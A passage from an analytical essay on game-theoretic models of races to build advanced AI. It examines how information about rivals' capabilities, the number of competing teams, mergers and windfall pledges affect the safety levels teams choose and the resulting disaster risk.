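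Bova and colleagues concentrate on races in which firms know each other's capabilities when they choose their safety levels. In their standard example, with two firms, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, each firm has an expected utility of 0.58 without a pledge. If the firms pledge everything, they have nothing left to race for, so they choose full safety and each gets 1 − e_wc. This leaves them better off as long as e_wc is no more than about 0.4. When the race is more dangerous, firms gain more from pledging and will accept causes they like less. If μ is 0.5, for instance, the limit rises to 0.75, which is higher than their enmity towards each other.

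Firms won't necessarily accept a weaker pledge more readily than a full one. At e_wc = 0.4, a half pledge lowers the disaster risk in the standard example from 23% to 15%, but it leaves each firm slightly worse off than no pledge (a payoff of 0.575 compared with 0.578). A full pledge removes the risk and gives each firm a payoff of 0.6.

These results don't depend on subtracting safety from capability either. *Strategic Preemption* models players who choose when to deploy, and finds that sharing enough of the prize removes its suicide region. But in both models, sharing works only if the winner can divide the prize. Profits are easy to divide, but a donation to good causes would do little to reassure a state that fears its rival's weapons.

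### Whether firms would keep the pledge

The calculations for the standard example concern an early pledge, which firms sign before anyone knows who is ahead. Bova and colleagues have the pledge take effect only if every firm signs, so that no firm is bound by it while its rivals hold out.

Bova and colleagues also consider a late pledge, which firms sign once they know each other's capabilities. The main obstacle is getting the leader to agree, because any pledge that benefits the leader also benefits the other firms. Suppose the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.6, and e_wc is 0.4. Pledging 53% of the winnings is enough to bring the leader to full safety and raises its expected utility from 0.6 to 0.79. A leader that isn't already fully safe will accept some pledge of this kind whenever e_wc is 0.5 or less. Bova and colleagues conclude from such comparisons that firms would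 rarely want to abandon an early pledge when they learn who is ahead. They say a leader might want to weaken the pledge but would still prefer it to having none.

Their own payoffs don't seem to support this. After a full pledge with e_wc = 0.4, the leader gets 0.6. Without the pledge it would get its safety level, which under public information is its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. With an enmity of 0.5, any leader more than 0.3 ahead would therefore do better without the pledge, and when μ is 2 this happens in 72% of races. In 56% of races the leader is at least 0.5 ahead and would be fully safe anyway, so it gains nothing from a pledge of any size. A leader that would often be willing to sign some pledge might therefore not keep the one it had already signed.

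The winner also has to honour its pledge. Bova and colleagues assume that it will, but they note O'Keefe and colleagues' concern that a firm with such a large windfall might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. If firms think the winner has only an even chance of honouring a full pledge, they will treat it as a half pledge. In the standard example, the disaster risk would then be 15% instead of zero, and the firms would be slightly worse off than if they had never signed.

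## What teams know about each other

The formula s = μ/(en) gives every team the same safety level because no team knows whether it is strong or weak. A team that does know can take more precautions if it is strong, but if it is weak it may decide that it has little to lose by taking fewer. Armstrong and colleagues base their claim that ignorance is safest on the equilibria they derive for such teams.

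### When each team knows only its own capability

Suppose all teams use the same rule to choose a safety level from their capability, and more capable teams get higher scores. (A team whose extra capability lowered its score would do better to throw some of it away.) The most capable team then always wins. In a two-team race, a team with capability c wins with probability c/μ, the probability that its rival's capability is below c.

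A reasonable guess is that safety is proportional to capability, so that s = c/K for some number K. To find K, suppose that one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its AI becomes less safe in the races it would have won anyway, so the cut costs it

ε × c/μ.

The gain comes from rivals whose scores were higher by less than ε. Stronger teams spend part of their extra capability on precautions, so scores are closer together than capabilities. A rival that is 0.1 more capable has a score only 0.1 × (1 − 1/K) higher. The cut therefore overtakes any rival that is more capable by up to ε/(1 − 1/K), and the chance of facing such a rival is this amount divided by μ. Winning one of these races is again worth e × s, which is now e × c/K. Multiplying the two gives a gain of

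ε × e × c/((K − 1)μ).

The gain equals the cost when K − 1 = e, so K is 1 + e. With n teams there are n − 1 rivals to overtake, and the same steps give K = e(n − 1) + 1. The equilibrium rule is therefore

s = c/(en − e + 1),

up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, K is 1.5. A team with a capability of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.2, a team with 1.2 chooses 0.8, and any team above 1.5 is fully safe. Weak teams take the risks because cutting safety harms a team only if it wins, and a weak team may expect to win only one race in ten.

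The range of capability, μ, doesn't appear in the rule because its two effects cancel. Widening the range makes close rivals rarer, which reduces the gain from cutting safety, but it also makes a team of any given capability less likely to win, which reduces the expected harm from the cut by the same proportion. A wider range lowers the risk only because the winner tends to be more capable.

The best of n teams has an average capability of nμ/(n + 1). As long as μ is below K, no team reaches full safety, and the disaster risk is

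1 − nμ/((n + 1)K).

Once μ is above K, a disaster can happen only if every team's capability is below K. The chance of that is (K/μ)ⁿ, and in such a race the winner's AI fails with an average probability of 1/(n + 1). The risk is therefore

Kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ).

### When every team knows every capability

Under public information, the winner's safety level depends on the capability gap, Δ, between the best team and the runner-up. The two teams in the earlier example have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, so the gap is 0.2. The runner-up can therefore win only by choosing a safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's.

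If the leader chooses 0.5, the runner-up can win with a safety level just under 0.3. Losing would give it only half of 0.5, or 0.25, so it competes. If the leader chooses 0.4, the runner-up would have to go below 0.2 to win, while losing gives it exactly 0.2, so it gives up. In general, it stops competing when the leader's safety level, s, satisfies

s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so s = Δ/e.

A leader whose gap is larger than e can be fully safe.

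Armstrong and colleagues show only that the runner-up has no reason to compete. A Nash equilibrium also requires that the leader has no reason to change its choice, and a winning leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing. Suppose the runner-up accepted defeat and chose full safety, since its precautions no longer matter to anyone. Its score would drop to −0.3, and the leader could become fully safe and still win. That would tempt the runner-up to compete again.

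The leader stays at Δ/e only if the runner-up's safety level is exactly Δ lower, at Δ(1 − e)/e, or 0.2 in the example. Both teams then score 0.5, so the model needs a rule that the stronger team wins a tie. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the same safety level for the runner-up as the limit of their model when luck disappears.

There are other equilibria. If the runner-up takes no precautions, its score is 0.7, and the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2 to stay level. The runner-up can't lower its safety any further, so it can't win and has no reason to change. This is also an equilibrium, but the disaster risk is 80% instead of 60%. There is an equilibrium for every runner-up safety level between 0 and 0.2, with the leader 0.2 above it, so the leader's safety level can be anywhere from Δ to Δ/e.

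All of these other equilibria require the runner-up to make a weakly dominated choice, one that is never better than some alternative and is sometimes worse. For example, taking no precautions is weakly dominated by choosing a safety level of 0.2. If the leader stays at 0.2 or below, the runner-up loses either way and gets the same payoff. If the leader rises to 0.3, a runner-up with no precautions wins and causes a certain disaster, while one at 0.2 loses and gets 0.15. If the leader rises above 0.4, the runner-up wins either way but gets a payoff only at 0.2.

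That is a good reason to expect the safest of these equilibria, and Emery-Xu and colleagues give another. When the team with the lower score has some chance of winning, they find only one equilibrium. As luck becomes less important, it approaches the safest one, where the leader's safety level is Δ/e. Which equilibrium the teams play still matters, because a runner-up's threat to be reckless can be credible if it has already dismantled its safety team. In the worst equilibrium, the leader's safety level is Δ, as if enmity were 1. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.4, this raises the risk under public information from 73% to 87%.

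The average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1). If μ is below e, no leader reaches full safety, and in the equilibrium with Δ/e the disaster risk is

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)).

If μ is above e, some gaps are larger than the leader needs, and the formula needs a correction for the part that goes to waste:

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

For two teams this simplifies to e/μ − e²/(3μ²).

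### Which condition is safest

The formulas give these disaster risks for two teams:

| | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | e = 0.5, μ = 0.4 | e = 0.5, μ = 2 | e = 1, μ = 0.4 | e = 1, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | μ/(2e) | 60% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Private information | c/(1 + e) | 82% | 19% | 87% | 33% |
| Public information | Δ/e | 73% | 23% | 87% | 42% |

The race is safest in every column when teams have no information, and the formulas imply the same for any number of teams and any enmity above zero. A team with no information expects to win half of its races, so it expects to bear the consequences of a cut in safety half of the time. A team that knows it is weak expects to bear them much less often.

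Strong teams don't make up for this by being more careful. Even a team with the highest possible capability, μ, chooses a safety level of μ/(1 + e), which is never more than the μ/(2e) it would choose if no team knew its own capability. This is because scores are closer together when teams know their own strength. With an enmity of 0.5, a team's score is only a third of its capability, so a small cut in safety lets it overtake three times as many rivals as it would if all teams were equally careful.

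Learning the rivals' capabilities as well can make a race safer or more dangerous. Suppose μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5. If the teams' capabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, the winner's safety level is 0.6 under private information and 0.4 under public information, because the stronger team now knows that its rival is close behind. If the capabilities are 0.5 and 0.1, the winner's safety level rises from 0.33 to 0.8, because the stronger team learns that its rival is far behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues identify the same two effects. Which effect is larger on average depends on enmity and μ.

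When μ is below e and e is below 1, public information is always safer than private information. The average winner's safety is μ/(n + 1) multiplied by 1/e under public information and by n/(en − e + 1) under private information. The public figure is higher whenever en is less than en − e + 1, which is true for every e below 1.

As μ grows, private information eventually becomes safer. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the two risks are equal when μ is about 1.67. For enmities up to about 0.62, the crossing is at

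μ = ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e).

Emery-Xu and colleagues write this condition with (1 + e)³ instead of (1 + e)², which would put the crossing at 2.42. This seems to be an error, because under the 2013 formulas private information is already safer at μ = 2.

When the teams are friendlier, μ must be higher before making capabilities public raises the risk instead of lowering it. The change comes at a μ of 2.17 for an enmity of 0.25 and 4.07 for an enmity of 0.1. At an enmity of 0.5, making capabilities public lowers the risk by up to 15 percentage points when μ is around 0.8 and raises it by up to 7.5 points when μ is around 3.3. At an enmity of 1, it never lowers the risk and raises it by up to 15 points.

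According to Armstrong and colleagues, private information is safer when μ is large because a team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. The chance that a given team is weak falls as 1/μ, so the chance that all n are weak falls as 1/μⁿ. Under public information, a race is dangerous whenever the runner-up is close to the leader, and the chance of that falls only as 1/μ. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, doubling μ from 10 to 20 cuts the risk from 0.75% to 0.19% under private information, but only from 4.9% to 2.5% under public information.

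### The race as an auction

In the column for e = 1 and μ = 0.4, private and public information give exactly the same risk. The derivations give no reason to expect this, since the winner's safety depends on its own capability when information is private and on its lead when information is public. Auction theory explains the match, though Armstrong and colleagues don't mention auctions.

With e = 1, a team under private information faces the same decision as a bidder in a first-price sealed-bid auction, where each bidder submits one secret bid and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. Someone who values a painting at £90 and wins it for £60 has a surplus of £30. A higher bid would have made winning more likely but reduced the surplus. The team's capability, c, corresponds to the painting's value, and its score, c − s, corresponds to the bid. Its safety level corresponds to the surplus,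 because c − (c − s) = s. A losing team, like a losing bidder, gets nothing.

In the textbook version of the auction, with two bidders and every value between 0 and some maximum equally likely, each bidder offers half of what the painting is worth to them. The race formula gives the same fraction when n = 2 and e = 1, because K is then 2 and a team keeps half of its capability as safety.

Under public information, the stronger team wins by just matching the best score its rival could reach, so it can keep the gap between their capabilities as safety. An open auction works the same way, with the price rising until the second-highest bidder drops out.

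The revenue equivalence theorem in auction theory states that these auctions earn the seller the same amount on average under the following conditions. Each bidder knows only their own value, the values are independent draws from the same distribution, and bidders care only about their own average gain. The bidder with the highest value wins, and a bidder with the lowest possible value expects to gain nothing. The winner's average surplus is then also the same. In the race, this means that the winner's average safety is the same, and so is the disaster risk.

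Under private information, the winner's capability averages nμ/(n + 1), and its safety level is 1/n of its capability. Under public information, its safety level equals its lead over the second most capable team. Both safety levels average μ/(n + 1), so the risk is 1 − μ/(n + 1) in both cases as long as μ is no more than 1.

When μ exceeds 1, the risks under public and private information differ because safety is capped. A bidder's surplus can be any size, but a team's safety level can't exceed 1, so the part of a lead above 1 adds no safety. Under public information, a team can already reach this cap. Under private information, a team keeps only 1/n of its capability as safety, so it doesn't reach the cap until its capability is n. At μ = 2, the risk is already 42% under public information and 33% under private information.

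When enmity is below 1, a losing team gets a share, 1 − e, of the winner's surplus, like a bidder who is slightly pleased when somebody else gets a bargain. Auction theorists have studied the opposite case, in which bidders dislike their rivals' surplus. *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis, 2003) finds that revenue equivalence then fails, and a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, earns more than a first-price auction. *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions* likewise finds that the two earn the same only if the bidders are purely self-interested or completely malicious.

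These results don't apply directly to the race, because the bidders in both papers don't know each other's values. They do suggest that the equality at e = 1 is a special case, and the race formulas confirm this. The ranking reverses when there is goodwill instead of spite. The private-information race, which resembles the first-price auction, then produces the higher winning score, and so the lower safety, if μ is below e.

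The runner-up's position explains why. *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions* points out that in some auctions a losing bid may still determine the winner's payoff, so a spiteful bidder can harm the winner. In the public race, a runner-up with some goodwill can instead help the leader. It knows it will lose, so it can hold its score down without giving anything up, which lets the leader be safer. A team that knows only its own capability can't be sure that it is the runner-up, and if it held back, it would lose the races it could have won.

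Emery-Xu and colleagues instead compare the race to an all-pay auction, in which losers also pay their bids. They use the comparison to describe how the winner is chosen when luck plays no part, and it works for that purpose. It fits the payoffs less well. A losing team that skimped on safety is no worse off for having done so, because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

Real teams probably know something about their rivals without knowing everything. At e = 1, the two information conditions on either side of this case carry the same risk, but that equality doesn't cover the case itself. Che et al. (2006) describe earlier work by Fang and Morris in which each of two bidders gets a noisy signal of the other's value, and revenue equivalence fails. A race with partial information could therefore be more or less dangerous than either condition.

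### Who would want to disclose

Before the teams know anything about their capabilities, they all prefer the same information condition, the one in which the winner is safest on average. Bova and colleagues note that, averaged over capabilities, each team has an equal chance of winning, so its expected payoff is the winner's average safety multiplied by a constant.

This agreement can disappear once teams know their own capabilities. The following figures, calculated from the 2013 equilibria for two teams with an enmity of 0.5, compare a race in which both capabilities stay secret with one in which both become public.

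If μ is 1, a team with a capability of 0.9 expects a payoff of 0.57 under secrecy and 0.66 under openness. A team with a capability of 0.1 also gains from openness, with its expected payoff rising from 0.17 to 0.34, so neither team would object if an inspector published both teams' results.

If μ is 2, a team with a capability of 1.9 has a payoff of 0.98 under secrecy, because it is fully safe and usually wins. Openness lowers that payoff to 0.83, because the team would have to cut its safety whenever its rival turned out to be close in capability. A team with a capability of 0.2 still prefers openness, which raises its payoff from 0.32 to 0.41. The stronger team would then oppose a disclosure rule, which would also make the race more dangerous on average.

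Emery-Xu and colleagues treat what teams know about each other as fixed, but they suggest studying races in which states can reveal their capabilities or spy on their rivals. They write that a state may demonstrate its strength to deter a rival, as the United States and the Soviet Union may have done with their hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953. They add that a state may also hide its progress, because even a proof of concept can attract more competition.

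### Examples from past races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of private and public information with four Cold War cases, two with a small gap between the competitors and two with a large one.

The space race is their example of a small gap that becomes public. The United States knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated it, and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority. After Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957, he made the American programme urgent. A test failed in December, and the first American satellite went up in January 1958.

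The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is cited as an example of a race with a large gap that everyone knows about. Most countries know that they are far behind the nuclear powers, and they agree to stay out of the race in exchange for peaceful nuclear technology.

In the missile race of the late 1950s, each side knew its own capability but not the other's. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States responded with a rapid build-up instead of giving in. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

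The model fits this case only loosely. In the model, a team with private information is uncertain about its rival, but its beliefs are correct on average, whereas the US Air Force was badly wrong. Building more missiles of an existing type also differs from building a new technology with fewer precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves separate races for new technology from races for larger arsenals.

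Their remaining case is South Africa, which built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 without provoking a race. They classify it as a small gap with private information, but South Africa was decades behind the nuclear powers that might have reacted. Secrecy may have prevented a race, but it can't have done so by hiding how close the competitors were.

The history of the atomic bomb suggests how much a single fact about a rival can matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But good news about a rival doesn't always slow a project already under way. The paper also cites Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

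### Whether knowledge is an information hazard

Armstrong and colleagues call the danger of extra information an information hazard and conclude that "we'd be better off not knowing". The formulas support this for a team's knowledge of its own capability, which always raises the risk unless the race is perfectly safe anyway. Knowledge of rivals, however, can make a race safer or more dangerous.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' article, uses "information hazard" more narrowly, to mean the extra risk when information is public rather than private. It finds that this hazard exists only when small leads are very likely to decide the race. The narrower meaning is more useful for policy because a government can require laboratories to publish their results or let them keep the results secret, but it can't remove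 a laboratory's knowledge of its own capability.

The strongest result therefore depends on the condition that is hardest to meet. Armstrong and colleagues defend that condition by pointing to researchers' ignorance of how hard AI would be and of which approach would work, but these two kinds of ignorance have different effects in their model. If AI turns out to be harder than expected for everyone, all capabilities fall together and the gaps between the teams stay the same. A team with twice as many good researchers as its rival would still have reason to think it was ahead. But if teams don't know which approach will work, a team that has bet on the wrong one may be far behind without realising it.

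Their defence is therefore reasonable when teams are trying very different approaches. It weakens as the teams converge on one approach and can measure how well it is working.

The teams' ignorance also has to last until they have fixed their precautions. The equilibrium would be the same if teams knew they would soon discover their capabilities but had to commit to a safety level first. Teams that commit before anyone knows who is ahead will therefore choose more precautions than teams that wait. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, committing early would remove a risk of 56% under private information or 42% under public information. The commitment would have to hold after the teams learned who was winning, and an early windfall pledge has the same difficulty.

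Teams in the model can't react to one another during the race, so information can only help them decide how much safety to give up, not help them cooperate. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information may do more good where agreements are possible, because states can then make their restraint depend on what they see their rivals doing. The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can react in this way. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which summarises that work, says that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep holding back. Secrecy may therefore be useful between teams that will race regardless, but harmful between teams that might otherwise slow down together.

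## How the number of teams matters

Armstrong and colleagues expected that too many teams could cause a race to the bottom. They found that extra teams always increase the risk of disaster both when teams know nothing about capabilities (no information) and when they know everything about them (public information). If μ and enmity are both 1, the risk with no information is 50% for two teams, 80% for five and 90% for ten. With public information, it is 67%, 83% and 91%.

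As a small exception, extra teams may do no harm at first in a race with no information, which is perfectly safe as long as μ is at least en. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 2, for example, there is no risk with up to four teams, but a fifth raises the risk to 20%.

### Why extra teams add danger

With no information, a team loses less by cutting safety when it has more rivals, because its own precautions matter only if it wins. Without the cut, it would win half the time in a race between two teams, but only a tenth of the time in a race between ten.

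The gain from the cut stays the same as the number of teams grows. More rivals make the best one stronger, but when every capability between 0 and μ is equally likely, a team is as likely to be just below a strong rival as just below a weak one. With ten teams instead of two, the gain from a cut is the same and the loss is a fifth as large, so each team chooses a fifth as much safety.

All ten teams would be better off if they were all fully safe. With μ and enmity both at 1, each team's expected utility is 0.01 in the equilibrium and 0.1 with full safety. With two teams, it is 0.25 in the equilibrium and 0.5 with full safety.

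Under public information, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. As Bova and colleagues point out, this lead is smaller on average when there are more firms, but the effect of one more team depends on how capable it is. If two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and enmity is 0.5, the winner's safety level is 0.4. Adding a third team with a capability of 0.5 changes nothing, while adding one with 0.85 cuts it to 0.1. A third team with 1.5 would win with a lead of 0.6 and be fully safe. A newcomer makes this race safer only if it beats the old leader by more than the old leader's own lead of 0.2.

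### The exception under private information

When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer. A team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/K, up to a maximum of 1, where K = en − e + 1, n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. If the maximum capability μ is above K, the risk of disaster is Kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ).

With an enmity of 0.5, K is 1.5 for two teams and 3 for five. The two risks are

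two teams: 1.5²/(3μ²) = 0.75/μ²

five teams: 3⁵/(6μ⁵) = 40.5/μ⁵

The risks with two teams and with five teams are equal when μ³ is 54, which makes μ about 3.78 and both risks about 5%. At higher values of μ, five teams are safer than two.

Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak teams take risks, and that the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. But extra teams also raise K, the capability a team needs to be fully safe. If μ is 5, each of two teams has a 30% chance of being below K, and both are below it 9% of the time. With five teams, each has a 60% chance, but all five are below it only 7.8% of the time. When every team is below K, the best of five is usually closer to K than the best of two, so its AI fails a sixth of the time on average instead of a third. The overall risk is therefore 1.3% with five teams and 3% with two.

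Because K keeps rising, adding teams lowers the risk only up to a point. Armstrong and colleagues plotted the risk only for two and five teams, so their graph doesn't show this limit. When μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.25% with four, then rises to 10% with nine and 17% with ten. For any μ, the race becomes very dangerous if there are enough teams.

The benefit of extra teams is also small, and it appears only in races that are already fairly safe. At an enmity of 0.5, having five teams instead of two lowers the risk by at most 1.7 percentage points, but can raise it by as much as 27 points when μ is around 1.75.

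### Changing how capability is distributed

These results all assume that capabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and μ. That assumption matters a lot for the effect of the number of teams but little for the effect of μ. The following calculations, which are not in the 2013 paper, keep the score at c − s and change only the distribution.

Suppose capability has an exponential distribution with an average of a. Most teams are then fairly weak, a few are far ahead, and capability has no upper limit. Among the teams that pass any given level of capability, the average distance beyond that level is always a.

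First take teams with no information, all at a safety level of s, and let one of them cut its safety by a tiny amount ε. With an exponential distribution, the chance of being just below a given level, by less than ε, is ε/a times the chance of being above it. A team's chance of being above its best rival is 1/n, since all n teams are equally likely to be the best. The cut therefore raises its chance of winning by ε/(an). Each extra win is worth e × s, and the cut costs ε/n as before, so the team stops cutting when

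es/(an) = 1/n, so s = a/e.

The number of teams no longer appears in the formula. Extra teams still reduce what a team loses by cutting safety, but they now reduce what it gains by the same proportion, because the best rival is likely to be so strong that few teams come close to it.

Under public information, the lead over the runner-up doesn't depend on the number of teams either. Whatever the runner-up's capability is, the leader is a team that has passed that level, so its lead has an exponential distribution with an average of a. The winner's safety level is the lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, and its average is

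(a/e) × (1 − exp(−e/a)),

where exp is the exponential function. If a is 0.5 and enmity is 1, the disaster risk is 50% with no information and about 57% with public information, for any number of teams.

A uniform distribution with a μ of 1 has the same average capability as the exponential distribution, 0.5. With two teams and no information, both give a risk of 50%. With ten teams, the risk rises to 90% under the uniform distribution but stays at 50% under the exponential one.

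The result under private information is nearly the same as under the other two conditions. When a is 0.5 and enmity is 1, the risk is about 55% with two teams and 54% with a very large number. The cap on safety causes this small drop.

Extra teams are therefore dangerous in the 2013 model because capability is uniformly distributed, not because safety is subtracted from it. The uniform distribution has an upper limit, and as teams are added, the capabilities of the best teams cluster just below it.

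### The same problem in price competition

Economists have studied the effect of extra competitors in a model that is mathematically the same. *Equilibrium with product differentiation* (Perloff and Salop, 1984) describes firms that sell competing brands. Consumers value the brands differently, and each buys one unit of the brand whose value most exceeds its price. Firms set prices knowing only how these values are distributed. A firm that raises its mark-up, the difference between its price and its cost, earns more on each sale but makes fewer sales.

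When enmity is 1, a team with no information faces the same choice as a firm setting its mark-up. Capability corresponds to the value a consumer places on a brand, safety to the mark-up, and winning the race to making the sale. The team's expected utility is its chance of winning multiplied by its safety level, just as a firm's expected profit per consumer is its chance of a sale multiplied by its mark-up. The equilibrium safety level therefore equals the equilibrium mark-up, as long as that mark-up is no more than 1. When enmity is lower, the derivation gives a safety level equal to the mark-up divided by enmity.

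Perloff and Salop prove that if the value anyone places on a brand has a limit, mark-ups fall towards zero as the number of firms grows. With many firms, each consumer's two favourite brands are both worth close to the maximum, so a small increase in price loses the customer. They also show that if values are exponentially distributed, the mark-up is the same for any number of firms. They think values probably have a limit, because consumers have limited money. One could similarly argue that a team's capability has a limit.

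But a limit alone doesn't determine how quickly mark-ups fall. Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms*, find that the speed depends on how common very high values are (the upper tail of the distribution). With a uniform distribution, mark-ups are proportional to 1/n. With a normal distribution, going from 10 firms to 1,000 only halves them. They also describe a distribution that has an upper limit but thins out so much near it that mark-ups fall very slowly. If very high values are more common than in an exponential distribution, mark-ups eventually rise as firms enter, because the best brand's lead over the second best tends to grow with the number of brands.

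The table applies their general formula for the mark-up to the race. Enmity is 1 and no team has any information. Each distribution has the spread that makes the risk 50% with two teams. The Pareto distribution, which economists often use to describe large fortunes, has an exponent of 3 here and produces many extreme values.

| Teams | Uniform | Normal | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
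| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 76% | 50% | 36% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 50% | 21% |
| 100 | 99% | 89% | 50% | 0% |

Gabaix and colleagues, who are mainly interested in markets with many firms, emphasise that extra firms have little effect on prices. But a race to build advanced AI is likely to have only a few serious competitors, and with so few teams the normal distribution gives much the same result as the uniform one. Going from two teams to ten reduces safety by 63% under the normal distribution and by 80% under the uniform one. Gabaix and colleagues also cite a study of small American markets in which mark-ups fell quickly as the number of firms rose from one to three, then levelled off. This evidence is about prices rather than safety, but it also suggests that the first few rivals matter most.

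The Pareto column shows the limit of the comparison with prices. A mark-up can keep rising as more firms enter, but safety can't exceed 1. The teams in this example reach that maximum when there are 21 of them, and adding more makes no difference.

Gabaix and colleagues also consider firms that see how good each other's products are before they set prices. The best firm then charges a mark-up equal to its lead over the second best. The winning team in the race model sets its safety level in the same way when information is public and enmity is 1. They find that when there are many firms, this mark-up changes with the number of firms in the same way as the mark-up in Perloff and Salop's model. Extreme leads raise the average mark-up more than they raise average safety, because any part of a lead above 1 adds no safety.

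Armstrong and colleagues give no evidence that capabilities are uniformly distributed. Gabaix and colleagues argue that a normal distribution is natural for consumers' tastes, which are the sum of many small influences. The same argument could apply to a team's capability. But if talent, computing power and data multiply one another's effects, the result is closer to a lognormal distribution, under which extra teams would eventually make the race safer. I still expect a second or third serious competitor to make most races more dangerous, but the model gives little reason to be confident about the effect of a tenth.

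### Extra labs in other models

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also finds that extra labs add danger, but partly for a different reason. In its main scenario, three labs use half of their computing power to make AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. With two labs, they use 11% and the chance is 53%. With four, they use 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance is 81%.

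These figures depend on the assumption that the total danger at a given speed is the same for any number of labs. One lab out of four therefore creates only a quarter of the danger, so it has less reason to slow down than one lab out of two. The paper also considers the opposite assumption, that each lab adds a fixed amount of danger. Each lab may then spend a smaller share on capability as more labs join, but the total danger still rises in every case the paper calculates, from one lab to five. The paper doesn't claim that the total always rises.

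In both versions, a new lab brings its own computing power, just as a new team in the 2013 model brings its own capability. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) finds that when the same resources are instead divided among more labs, the industry devotes more of them to speed.

Adding competitors may do less harm if they can see each other slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that keep advancing a dangerous technology until they choose to stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go past a certain point. The last firm still running would stop there, so its rival can safely stop first. Fudenberg and Koh say the argument extends to any number of firms, because each one can expect the rest to stop after it does. However, every firm has to observe all the others and trust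 them to reason this way, which seems much harder with ten firms than with two.

### The advice to merge teams

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the best way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. In their model, a merger just leaves one fewer team. The merged team has the same chance of being strong or weak as any other, and it gains nothing from having twice as many researchers.

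In a race with many teams, most mergers lower the risk only slightly. With no information and with μ and enmity both at 1, going from ten teams to nine lowers the risk from 90% to 89%, while going from three to two lowers it from 67% to 50%. If the last two teams merge, the risk falls from 50% to zero, because a team without rivals has no reason to give up any safety.

A real merger would probably create a stronger team, so its effect would depend on who merged. Take three teams with capabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, an enmity of 1 and public information. The leader is 0.4 ahead, so the disaster risk is 60%. Suppose merging teams add their capabilities. If the two weaker teams merge, their combined capability is 0.8, the leader is only 0.1 ahead, and the risk rises to 90%. If the leader merges with the second team instead, the merged team is 1.1 ahead of its rival and can be fully safe.

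The next table shows the average risk for three teams with uniformly distributed capabilities, again with public information and with μ and enmity both set to 1.

| Merger | Disaster risk |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Any two teams, as in the 2013 model | 67% |
| The two strongest, adding their capabilities | 13% |
| The strongest and the weakest, adding their capabilities | 50% |
| The two weakest, adding their capabilities | 75% |

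On average, merging the two weakest teams doesn't change the risk. The merger sometimes brings them closer to the leader and sometimes puts them well ahead of it, and these effects cancel out. The most useful merger is between the two strongest teams, but competition authorities would be most likely to block that one.

Adding the merging teams' capabilities is probably too optimistic, since the two teams may duplicate each other's work. Suppose instead that a merged team is only as capable as the better of its two parts. If the two strongest teams merge, the leader's advantage increases, because its closest rival is then the team that was third. Any other merger leaves the advantage unchanged. If the two partners are chosen at random, the average risk is 67%, the same as in the 2013 model.

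Armstrong and colleagues say that dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and that the new teams would have to forget each other's capabilities. Those situations are private-information races with a high μ, where the benefit is small. In their model, each new team can also be as capable as the old one, but a laboratory that split in two would have to divide its staff and computers.

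Teams that won't merge may still agree to share the prize. When Bova and colleagues add the windfall pledge to the model, firms are more willing to give up their winnings when there are more competitors, because the race they would avoid is more dangerous. With μ at 2, an enmity of 0.5 and public information during the race, two firms would accept a full pledge if they considered the donations no more than 42% as bad as a disaster. The limit is 54% with three firms and 67% with five. With three or more firms, they would sign even if they would rather a rival kept the money than see it go to the chosen causes. But the pledge takes effect only if every firm signs, and each additional firm could refuse.

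## When the higher score does not always win

In the 2013 model, a team with a score of 0.301 always beats a team with 0.3. A tiny cut in safety can therefore decide a race between close rivals while adding almost no risk. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* calls the assumption that the higher score always wins extreme, especially under public information, where both teams know exactly how small a cut would put them ahead. Real projects also depend on luck and on decisions whose effects nobody can predict.

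The assumption that the higher score always wins matters less when teams know nothing about capabilities, because a small cut in safety then raises a team's chance of winning only slightly. It matters most when teams know that they are equally capable, because each then gains by taking slightly fewer precautions than the other, until neither takes any.

### A cliff in the payoffs

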